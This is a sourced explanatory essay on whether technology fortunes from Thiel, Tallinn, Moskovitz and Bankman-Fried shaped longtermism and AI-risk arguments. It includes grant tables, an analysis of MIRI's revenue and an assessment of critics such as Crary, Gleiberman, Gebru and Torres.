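# Technology fortunes and the case for AI risk: did the funders shape the arguments?

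## The donors, the institutions and the suspicion

People who had grown rich in technology or cryptocurrency funded much of the early research into whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. They also funded much of the academic work on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The donors most discussed in the debate about this money are Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. Everyone agrees that they provided funding, but people disagree about whether it shaped the ideas.

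The simplest version of the suspicion is based on the order of events. A small circle with ties to Silicon Valley began to worry about superintelligent machines, and rich technologists paid to turn that worry into a research field. Philosophers then produced a moral theory that gives this danger priority over malaria and poverty. If the priority came first, the theory looks as if it was devised to justify it.

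In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) writes that "Longtermism comes before not after EA," or effective altruism, a movement that made its name with cheap, well-tested help for the global poor. In Crary's account, longtermism circulated among technologists from the 1990s, and Oxford philosophers later gave it a respectable form. The usual account is that effective altruists started with poverty and arrived at the far future by thinking harder about who else they could help. Mollie Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, a working paper from the University of Antwerp, argues that "the outer justification has changed" while the underlying agenda (superintelligent AI, space colonisation, human enhancement) stayed the same, and that this agenda suits the financial interests of the movement's funders.

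Defenders instead hold that the arguments existed before the money and persuaded people who happened to be rich. A third reading is that donors' money let some thinkers keep working while others had to find another job. This could be true even if donors neither invented the arguments nor were persuaded by them.

### The terms

AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Effective altruism in depth* describes loss of control as people having as little say over their future as chimpanzees now have over theirs.

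An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines it this way and lists a badly programmed superintelligence as one example, alongside nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroid impacts. A world war or a pandemic from which civilisation recovers falls outside the definition, however many people it kills.

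Effective altruism is a movement to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or effort. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded it at Oxford around 2010. Its standard early example was the mosquito net, which costs little and prevents deaths from malaria.

MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. People in these circles had mostly spoken of "x-risk reduction", which MacAskill thought clumsy and too narrow, since someone could care about the long-run future without thinking mainly about extinction. Longtermism originally meant the view that what matters most about an action today is its effect on the very long-run future. MacAskill later called that view "strong longtermism" and kept the plain word for the milder view that the long-run future is one key priority among others, partly because he expected the milder view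 to win wider support.

A longtermist of either kind has reason to work on AI only if they also believe that AI could plausibly wreck the long-run future and that work done now can lower the odds. One who thinks AI is harmless can worry about engineered pathogens or the design of political institutions instead. People can also reject longtermism and still worry about AI for the sake of those alive today, if the danger seems large and near. Longtermism adds a ranking of priorities. If the future could hold vastly more people than the present, a small cut in the chance of extinction may count for more than a large and certain benefit to people living now.

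The order of events is harder to establish than the simple suspicion about funders implies. The word "longtermism" dates from 2017, but Bostrom had published a version of the argument by 2003, and the hopes for space travel and machine intelligence that Crary and Gleiberman point to are older still. So critics and defenders can agree on all the dates and still disagree about when the theory began.

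### Who paid and who received

Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and gave largely through the Thiel Foundation. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, helped build the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and gives jointly with his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (October 2022), he had founded it expressly to give away nearly all the proceeds. FTX declared bankruptcy the next month, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Other technology donors, including Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave to some of the same institutions.

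Two of the organisations in this history are mainly grantmakers. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began in 2011 as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in 2017, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion board. Its staff recommend grants and Good Ventures decides whether to pay for them, so each grant reflects the donors' judgement as well as the staff's. The FTX Future Fund, through which Bankman-Fried gave to longtermist causes, opened in 2022 with MacAskill among its advisers and collapsed with FTX the same year.

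The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of the recipients. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. Its staff have worked on how to make smarter-than-human machines safe. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists three of the four fortunes among its largest contributors: the Thiel Foundation, Tallinn, and Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures.

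Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's largest dangers and prospects. Its researchers were among the first to bring superintelligent AI into academic journals, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Despite its outside funding, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to the closing statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*.

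Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies and makes its own grants. In 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

The Centre for Effective Altruism is the movement's organising body. It runs conferences, supports student and city groups, and hosts the EA Forum. The Global Priorities Institute, at Oxford from 2018 to July 2025, had a more academic purpose. By its own account, its philosophers, economists and psychologists worked on unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good, and tried to interest other academics in them.

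Some of the people involved held several roles at once. Tallinn donated to the field and helped found institutes within it. MacAskill worked at the Global Priorities Institute, co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and advised a fund that gave money to the Centre. These overlaps make it hard to tell whether the donor behind a given grant was influencing the thinkers or being influenced by them.

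### Motivated and post hoc justification

Critics of longtermism often treat two charges as one. In motivated justification, people build or accept an argument because they want its conclusion, whether or not they notice. In post hoc justification, they give a reason for a priority they have already adopted.

Suppose a woman takes up swimming because her friends swim. A year later her doctor tells her that swimming has lowered her blood pressure, and from then on she gives her health as the reason she swims. Her justification is post hoc, because the habit came first. But it isn't motivated, because she didn't go looking for it and would have stopped swimming if the doctor had told her it was bad for her heart.

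Suppose instead that the doctor says nothing, and a neighbour calls her swimming a waste of time. Stung, she searches online until she finds two articles in favour of swimming, skipping five against it. This time her justification is both post hoc and motivated. It may still be correct, because her hopes don't change how swimming affects blood pressure. Motivated justification can also come before a decision, as when a man who wants a new car convinces himself that he needs one and then buys it.

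Dates can show that a justification came after the conclusion it supports, but not that it was the product of motivated reasoning. That depends on whether the person would have accepted an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion, which no archive records directly. A philosopher who worries about AI and later works out a general theory of why the future matters may be doing ordinary philosophy, which often consists of looking for the principle behind a judgement one already holds. The order of events would be the same if the philosopher wanted a respectable justification for a view held for other reasons.

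The motive does not have to involve money. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, told MIT Technology Review that putting artificial general intelligence at the top of a list of good causes is "very strange", and compared it to trying to justify a wish to think about science fiction instead of real people. She is alleging motivated justification, but the motive is fascination with the subject, which a researcher could have without ever having met a donor.

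### Four ways money can act on ideas

**Invention.** A donor can cause an idea to exist by commissioning an argument or by creating a reward that someone sets out to earn. This is the most serious version of the suspicion, and it requires the most evidence. There must be evidence that the money, or a credible prospect of it, came before the argument, and that the donor's wish was linked to the author's work.

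Donors can also shape a field through selection, by deciding who is able to keep working in it. Imagine twenty new philosophy PhDs, ten drawn to longtermism and ten not. A foundation funds posts for eight of the longtermists, while two of the others find jobs on the ordinary market. Eight of the ten who remain in the profession are now longtermists, up from half, though nobody has changed their mind or written anything insincere. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the funded institutes, told MIT Technology Review that a few key funders "either consciously or unconsciously select" for ideas that suit them, and that researchers must speak the funders' language to rise. His second point goes beyond selection, since people who learn a language to get a grant may end up thinking in it. Testing a claim of selection would require knowing who applied and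 failed, which published lists of grants leave out.

Money can help promote an existing idea through conferences, fellowships, student groups and publicity for books. Much of this promotion is open and deliberate. The Centre for Effective Altruism lists running conferences that promote the movement's ideas and working with the media among its main activities. Crary describes the story of longtermism as one about how money gives ideas "a foothold with the public". Crary's earlier essay, *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), attributes the movement's success to its compatibility with existing economic arrangements instead of the quality of its moral thinking. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, makes the similar but milder claim that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Both claims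 are about why the ideas spread, and both could be true of ideas that their authors reached independently.

Donors can discourage rival research and criticism. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* argues that institutes studying the existential risks of AI get money from billionaires who are building AI, while research into the harm profitable applications do today struggles to find any funder. *A Harmful Idea*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, contains the allegation that people who question the framework itself will never get a grant from effective altruists. But in 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a contest for criticism of the movement, and the FTX Future Fund offered prizes for critical perspectives on AI. The Global Priorities Institute also lists among its publications several papers in which David Thorstad, a philosopher on its staff, challenged the case for giving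 existential risk so much weight. A contest shows that funders welcomed some criticism, but it can't show what people chose not to write for fear of losing their next grant.

Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. If a thinker published an argument years before meeting a donor, that is strong evidence against invention, but the donor may still be the reason the argument has fifty defenders today and a rival has five. A paid publicity campaign proves promotion, but someone may have worked out the idea alone and unpaid. A critic's rejected proposal could reflect discouragement, or it could just have been weak. The effects can also run in opposite directions, since a foundation might promote a view energetically and also fund its best critics.

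The funding does not settle whether the arguments for longtermism or AI risk are sound. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Crary also makes a separate argument that longtermists' abstract sums of wellbeing leave injustice out of view. The history of the funding matters most to people who cannot judge the arguments for themselves and go by how many experts accept them, because selection and promotion can both raise that number without improving the arguments.

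## What the four donors gave, to whom and when

The four donors gave on such different scales that ranking them by total is of little use. Thiel's foundation gave MIRI about $1.6 million over several years. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to work on AI.

The MIRI sums in the table come from MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which the institute last updated in April 2026. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

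| Donor | Recipient | Years | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel Foundation | MIRI | 2006 to 2021 at the latest | $1,627,000 |
| Tallinn, personally | MIRI | 2011 or earlier onward | $1,631,447 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (mostly Tallinn's money) | MIRI | 2019 onward | $3,372,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | All recipients | 2025 | About $35 million |
| Open Philanthropy (mostly Moskovitz and Tuna's money) | MIRI | 2016 onward | $15,925,143 |
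| Coefficient Giving (the same organisation, renamed) | AI safety, security and field-building | 2024 | $168 million |
| Coefficient Giving | The same | 2025 | $351 million |
| Coefficient Giving | The same | 2026 | Over $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient Giving with Good Ventures | Programmes GiveWell recommends | 2026 | $1 billion |
| Alameda Research (Bankman-Fried's trading firm) | MIRI | 2021 at the latest | $132,226 |
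| FTX Future Fund | All recipients | February to June 2022 | About $132 million, including investments |
| FTX Future Fund | Longview Philanthropy | 2022 | $15 million announced |
| FTX Future Fund | Centre for Effective Altruism | 2022 | $13.9 million announced |

### Peter Thiel

Thiel began supporting MIRI in 2006, six years after its founding. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on a longevity website, records $100,000 in matching funds that February and half of a $400,000 match in May 2007. A donor who offers matching funds promises to give a dollar for every dollar others give, up to a limit.

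The institute's tax filings list a smaller amount from Thiel in 2007, $125,000, along with $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. These figures come from *SIAI* (2011), an outside supporter's review of the filings for 2002 to 2009, named after the institute's initials at the time. Both figures for Thiel could be right, since matching money arrives only as others give and may arrive in a later tax year.

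Thiel and a handful of other large donors supplied most of the revenue, although the supporter had expected to find a broad base of small donations. The growth in donations from 2006 came from new large donors. The institute was small enough that a theft of $118,803 in 2009 cost it nearly a fifth of that year's receipts.

Thiel also worked with MIRI and the inventor Ray Kurzweil to start the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on machine intelligence and other emerging technologies. The first took place at Stanford in 2006. Admission was free until 2008, when MIRI began to charge for tickets and accept sponsors, and by 2010 the Summit made a surplus. Recordings reached hundreds of thousands of people online. The Summit was more promotion than research, and it began years before effective altruism had a name.

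MIRI now lists the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor, meaning it has given less than $500 in the last five years. Almost all of Thiel's support therefore came before AI risk became a well-funded field.

### Jaan Tallinn

MIRI's total for Tallinn's personal donations is within $5,000 of its total for Thiel's. Tallinn was a donor by February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff about their work and finances.

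More of Tallinn's money has gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019. Several assessors judge each application separately, a computer procedure combines their judgements into proposed grants, and the donor makes the final decision. Tallinn publishes his priorities for the money, which include liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches for AI. In 2025 the fund made 89 grants totalling about $35 million. Tallinn reported making $51 million in grants in 2024, including grants outside the fund.

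If the fund's grants are counted as his, Tallinn has given MIRI about $5 million, three times as much as Thiel. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. A co-founder can help choose an institute's purpose and first staff before it receives any grants, and lists of donations don't record this influence.

### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $15.9 million, more than any other named donor, but this is a small part of what Moskovitz and Tuna have funded. When Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, it put its total since 2014 at more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It now reports over $8 billion across more than 6,000 grants.

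Some of this money came from donors other than the couple. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes the staff as "outsourced foundation staff" for Good Ventures, but they also advise other donors. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. In 2024 Good Ventures used its final say to turn down whole areas of work.

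The organisation began funding AI safety in 2015. According to the letter, these early grants "jumpstarted the field", which overstates their role, since MIRI was already fifteen years old and the Future of Humanity Institute ten. But many of the early grants did go to new and very small projects. In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a summer programme for people who wanted to work on AI safety. The programme, since renamed MATS, started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and now trains around 100 people in each of several cohorts a year.

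The newest AI figures, from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, cover technical safety research, security and field-building. Commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 the organisation committed slightly more than it had in the whole of 2025. In March, the chief executive had warned in a letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year.

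Individual grants have grown too. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is ten times the total MIRI has received from Open Philanthropy. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, $68 million over three. Coefficient also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute, twelve days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

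### Sam Bankman-Fried and the FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's money appears on MIRI's list only as the $132,226 from Alameda Research. When the FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, it announced that it would give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it reported about $132 million in grants and investments. It chose some of these through its own staff and an open call for applications, and gave dozens of outsiders budgets to distribute on its behalf.

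Two of the largest grants on the fund's published list were for organisations in which MacAskill held positions while he advised the fund. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, was to receive $15 million, and the Centre for Effective Altruism $13.9 million. This was a conflict of interest, whatever anyone intended. But the grants can't explain why MacAskill became a longtermist, because he had proposed the word "longtermism" five years before the fund opened.

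Recipients never received some of this money and returned some of the rest. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The fund's list is good evidence of what Bankman-Fried's advisers and staff wanted to support, but it doesn't reliably show how much recipients had to spend.

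### Other technology money

Other donors came before these four. Brian and Sabine Atkins provided MIRI's first funding in 2000, from money Brian had earned in an internet business. Neither appears on MIRI's current donor list, which includes only donors who wish to be recognised. In 2005 James Martin, a computing author and consultant, gave Oxford about $100 million to found a school for research on the problems of the coming century. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened as part of that school.

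Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015 for a programme of AI safety research grants. Vitalik Buterin has given MIRI $5.4 million, most of it in one surprise gift of ether, Ethereum's currency, that MIRI valued at $4,378,159 in May 2021. The same year he gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu, another cryptocurrency, worth about $665 million on paper. That is more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI work in 2024 and 2025 together.

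MIRI's largest supporter is an anonymous cryptocurrency investor outside this group. MIRI announced in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) that the investor had given it tokens that it sold for $15,592,829. The investor had earlier given about $1 million, for a total of about $16.6 million, more than Open Philanthropy gave.

### One institute's income

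According to MIRI's list, Thiel has given roughly a tenth as much as Open Philanthropy, but he gave when the institute's budget was far smaller. Comparing each gift with the institute's income that year better shows how much the donor mattered. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives the income figures from tax filings for 2010 onward.

MIRI's staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that about $250,000 of the past year's income had come from Thiel. That is around 27% of the $914,898 in revenue reported in the 2010 filing, which included fees and ticket sales, and 33% of donations alone. The staff roughly estimated the year's income at only $500,000 to $700,000, which would put Thiel's share at 36% to 50%.

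Open Philanthropy granted MIRI about $7.7 million in 2020, but MIRI reported only $7.6 million in contributions from all donors that year, so it can't have recorded the whole grant in 2020. Spread evenly over 2020 and 2021, the grant comes to about $3.85 million a year.

| Year | Donor | Gift | MIRI's revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Thiel | About $250,000 | $914,898 | 27% |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | About $3.85 million | $7,839,756 | 49% |
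| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | About $3.85 million | $25,558,423 | 15% |
| 2021 | Anonymous investor | $15,592,829 | $25,558,423 | 61% |

Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's revenue fell from about half in 2020 to 15% in 2021, even though the assumed gift is the same in both years, because the anonymous investor and Buterin gave so much in 2021. A longer period evens out such swings. MIRI's revenue from 2016 to 2024 came to $57.5 million, and if all of Open Philanthropy's $15.9 million arrived in those years, it made up 28% of the total, almost exactly Thiel's share in 2010.

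In 2010, $250,000 would have covered more than four and a half months of MIRI's expenses, compared with twelve days in 2020.

How much MIRI needed a donor depends on its spending as well as the donor's share of its income. MIRI spent $644,669 in 2010, and without Thiel's gift it would still have covered its costs with about $20,000 to spare. Without Open Philanthropy's $3.85 million in 2020, it would have had a deficit of about $3.7 million to meet from savings. By this test, MIRI needed Open Philanthropy in 2020 more than it needed Thiel in 2010. The test is imperfect, because an institute that expects a large gift hires people it otherwise wouldn't. Thiel's first gifts may also have mattered more than his 2010 gift, since he made them when the institute was just starting to attract large donors.

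Timing can also hide a donor's importance. The terms of the anonymous 2021 gift let MIRI spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024 and the remainder from 2025. MIRI recorded nearly all the income from the gift at once. From 2022 to 2024, its revenue was under $2 million a year, while it spent between $5.3 million and $6.9 million a year. The gift could have paid for between 36% and 47% of its expenses in each of those years without appearing as new income.

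Some recipients limit this kind of reliance. GiveWell (2017) caps support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating costs. Thiel in 2010 and Open Philanthropy in 2020 both exceeded that level at MIRI. A donor with such a share can put an institute's plans at risk by leaving, which gives its staff a reason to care what the donor thinks. The accounts contain nothing about whether Thiel or Moskovitz ever used that position to change MIRI's arguments.

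### AI compared with the same donors' other causes

Moskovitz and Tuna also give heavily to causes unrelated to AI risk. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase in the year's commitment from $175 million to $1 billion. The money goes to programmes such as childhood vaccination in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and iron-fortified flour in India. The new commitment nearly doubles what Coefficient had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the charity's grants from all its donors totalled $418 million in 2025, less than half of Coefficient's commitment for 2026.

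AI's share of Coefficient's giving was already growing. In 2025 it was about a third, or $351 million out of just over $1 billion. Total giving had risen by more than half that year, which implies a 2024 total of roughly $650 million and an AI share of about a quarter. For 2026, the expected AI commitments and the commitment to GiveWell are around $1 billion each, and Coefficient is also expanding its other global health work.

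The $1 billion is evidence against the claim that these donors lost interest in the poor once they discovered AI, but the shift in balance may not be permanent. Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026). It expects more philanthropic money in future, much of it dependent on the value of volatile assets, and wants health charities to be ready to use it. To spend so much so quickly, it has lowered its standard for health grants, from saving a year of healthy life for about $50 to saving one for about $100.

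A belief in rapid AI progress is also part of the reason Coefficient and Good Ventures spent more on health, including malaria and vaccines. They think that advanced AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid, so they see more value in giving now.

Coefficient's spending on farm animal welfare is harder to compare with its AI budget, because its annual letter gives the programme's results but no total in dollars. Coefficient hired Lewis Bollard to lead this work in 2015, the same year it started funding AI safety. The letter credits the programme with improving conditions for over 3 billion animals, mainly by getting companies to change how their suppliers treat them.

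### Gaps in the record

Anonymous gifts are the most obvious gap. Besides the 2021 donor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists two other unnamed Ethereum investors among its largest contributors, one who gave in 2017 and one in 2026. Nobody outside the institute can check whether such donors owned shares in an AI company or had other ties to its staff.

Matching funds could inflate the totals for both ordinary and large donors. MIRI's published figures for recent supporters include matching money that their gifts brought in, and don't separate gifts from matches. Suppose a programmer gives $1,000 and a richer donor matches it. If MIRI credits the programmer with $2,000 and the richer donor with $1,000, the list shows $3,000 when the institute received $2,000.

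Donors also give through intermediaries. MIRI lists $412,252 from the Future of Life Institute and $788,994 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaking fund within effective altruism. Both collect money from other donors, and some of what they gave MIRI may have come from people listed elsewhere under their own names, so the total listed for a donor is often a minimum for what that donor gave.

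The word "gave" covers several different events. Coefficient's AI figures are commitments, some of which it will pay over two or three years, and it does not publish every grant. MIRI valued the anonymous investor's tokens at the price it sold them for, whereas nobody could be sure of selling Buterin's Shiba Inu holding for its paper value. A grant announced by the FTX Future Fund might have been paid in full, in part or not at all, or paid and later returned.

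The Future Fund's $132 million also included investments. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried's FTX each invested in the AI company Anthropic, and the donation totals don't include that money.

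## The case that longtermism was built to justify what its funders wanted

Critics who think longtermism exists to justify what its funders already wanted rely mainly on a history of ideas, and only a little on grant totals. The history begins on email lists in the 1990s and runs to the books that Ord and MacAskill published in 2020 and 2022. Crary, Gleiberman and Émile Torres each tell a version of it. Torres, a philosopher, belonged to the longtermist community for years before turning against it, partly in work with Gebru.

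None of the four sets out the argument in numbered steps, but what they have in common comes to this:

1. The practical agenda of superintelligent AI, space colonisation and human enhancement is older than the theory.
2. The theory supports that agenda and little else.
3. The agenda suits the funders.
4. The theory's authors depend on the funders.
5. So the best explanation of the theory is that it serves to justify the agenda.

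Documents can confirm or refute much of the first four claims. The last is an inference, and it fails if another explanation fits the same facts equally well.

### The agenda is older than the theory

Transhumanists want people to use technology to escape ageing, disease and the limits of the human mind. The Extropians, a libertarian group that formed around Max More in the 1980s, were the first modern transhumanists to organise. In Crary's account, Bostrom joined their email list as a graduate student, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and began restating transhumanist ideas for academic philosophers.

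Crary gives the most weight to Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" and calls it the first formulation of longtermism. Bostrom argued that if humanity could settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay would mean that more than 10²⁹ human lives are never lived. He concluded that utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, should still put safety ahead of speed in developing technology, because extinction would lose all of those lives and a delay only some.

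Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, looked for the same ideas in the early records of effective altruism. She followed the movement's online discussions for four years, collected over 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them. Ord recalls in *The Precipice* that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met, in 2003. They were working together by 2004, three years before Ord thought of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to fight poverty. Bostrom helped create the group's first logo. In 2007 Carl Shulman, who became one of the movement's most influential thinkers, posted an agenda that Gleiberman considers virtually identical to today's longtermism.

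These dates are the best-documented part of the case, and they count against the popular story that a poverty movement took up AI only later. Crary once told something close to that story in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, which called longtermism "an outgrowth of Effective Altruism", but her 2026 lecture says longtermism came first. The two accounts are compatible if the essay is about the movement that took the name and the lecture is about the ideas behind it, but Crary doesn't explain the change.

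But parts of the theory are older than transhumanist email lists. Crary divides longtermism into a moral claim, that an extra person with a good enough life makes the world better, and a factual claim, that humanity is now unusually powerful and unusually likely to destroy itself. Philosophers had argued about the moral claim for decades. In 1973 J. J. C. Smart called it "temporally parochial" to deny future generations equal value. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) closes by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because extinction would also prevent all later human history.

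Parfit published this in the year Moskovitz was born, so no technology donor paid for it. Gleiberman cites Smart and Parfit in a footnote, and Crary credits Parfit with the idea of population ethics, the field that asks how to value the number and quality of future lives. Neither explains how anyone could have designed a theory with these origins to suit its funders. They could reply that longtermism's factual claim, that superintelligence is the chief danger, did come from transhumanist circles. Their history would then bear on the factual half of longtermism but hardly on the moral half.

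### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru and Torres trace the history to early twentieth-century eugenics. Their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is named after an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence, cosmists want to remake the universe, and rationalists here are a community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve human reasoning.

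Jaiswal (2025), summarising the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that Gebru and Torres used writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on money and organisations, and histories of eugenics. They argue that the seven movements share an ancestry, because eugenicists developed transhumanism, and that they still share members, hopes of utopia, fears of apocalypse and a preoccupation with IQ. Their main target is the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The paper therefore supports the claim about ancestry better than it supports any claim about why particular philosophers became longtermists.

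Other academics have taken up this genealogy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses it to argue that the promised utopia leaves out Black and marginalised people. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethicists think this genealogy undermines the legitimacy of AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Ozy Brennan replied with *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label picks out assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. But Brennan points out that it also groups Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research indefinitely, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan adds that effective altruists often accept the argument about AI risk without accepting transhumanism.

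Gebru and Torres have answered part of this. They concede that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between the two, Torres says that the opposing camps want much the same future and disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That fairly describes Yudkowsky and Andreessen, but not effective altruists who fear AI and don't want to become posthuman.

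### Did the reasons change for show?

One would also expect continuity if Bostrom had found a good argument, since people who accept an argument keep acting on it and look for better ways to present it. Even changing the reasons given for a cause can be innocent. Florence Nightingale campaigned for clean hospitals because she believed foul air spread disease, and later reformers continued the campaign but cited germs instead.

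Gleiberman's charge that only the "outer justification" changed therefore requires evidence that transhumanists changed it for appearances. The working paper offers one piece of such evidence. In 2002 James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, advised the movement to reject its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and to support government action to make new technologies safe and share them fairly. He thought this would win the public and political support that transhumanists needed.

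Hughes was proposing new politics for strategic reasons, but he was writing about democracy and fairness. The advice Gleiberman describes contains no mention of a moral theory about future generations, and she doesn't connect the document to Ord or MacAskill. Bostrom published *Existential Risks* in the same year, so that paper is unlikely to have been a response to Hughes.

MIRI was already making a charitable case for its work in 2002, when it asked donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else. Gleiberman quotes this as an early case of transhumanists presenting their project as philanthropy. Nobody at Oxford therefore had to add the charitable justification later.

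Her other evidence is a footnote comparing the Extropians' goals with the projects that the FTX Future Fund promoted in 2022. She finds the same agenda in both periods, including prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and charter cities, which have their own laws. The odd items are the most telling, because a theory about future generations gives a much more obvious reason to prevent extinction than to found charter cities. Their inclusion suggests that some of the agenda came from the tastes of a social circle. But similar project lists don't show intent, because people who have moved in the same circles for twenty years tend to share enthusiasms.

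Gleiberman also interprets the movement's warnings about AI as a tactic by which transhumanists disarmed their critics, admitting the dangers of technologies they still wanted built. Bostrom did say that it would be "a huge tragedy" if machine intelligence were never developed. Gleiberman also points out that Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in the name of safety, and that OpenAI's products later set off a race to build larger models. But she allows that spending on safety may have sped up harm "inadvertently", and a grant that backfires isn't evidence of a hidden aim.

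Yudkowsky is harder to fit into this account. He started out trying to bring about superintelligence, but grew more anxious about it in the early 2000s. He now wants the United States to halt AI research, and would have it destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Gebru's example of someone who warns about AI while building it is Musk, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded an AI company the same year. That description fits Musk well, but Yudkowsky is not promoting AI when he asks governments to bomb data centres.

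### Does the theory support only that agenda?

Climate change is the critics' main example. Torres points out in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) that Ord gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, compared with 1 in 10 for superintelligent machines. A theory about the long-run future might be expected to put the climate near the top of its list. Tallinn told CNBC in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without runaway warming. Thiel had complained in 2014 that people were thinking far too much about the climate and far too little about AI.

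Ord argues that environmental damage is unlikely to cause extinction directly and more likely to cause political instability, which could make another disaster possible. Crary sees no reason why an indirect cause should be less urgent. She suspects that AI ranks higher partly because it looks like a problem that longtermists have the tools to solve, whereas serious climate action would require social change that their rich supporters dislike.

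The theory's arithmetic alone doesn't put AI ahead of other extinction risks. Torres quotes a calculation by MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, which assumes that 10¹⁴ people are still to live. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶, or one million, lives. The result is the same whether the danger comes from AI, a virus or an asteroid.

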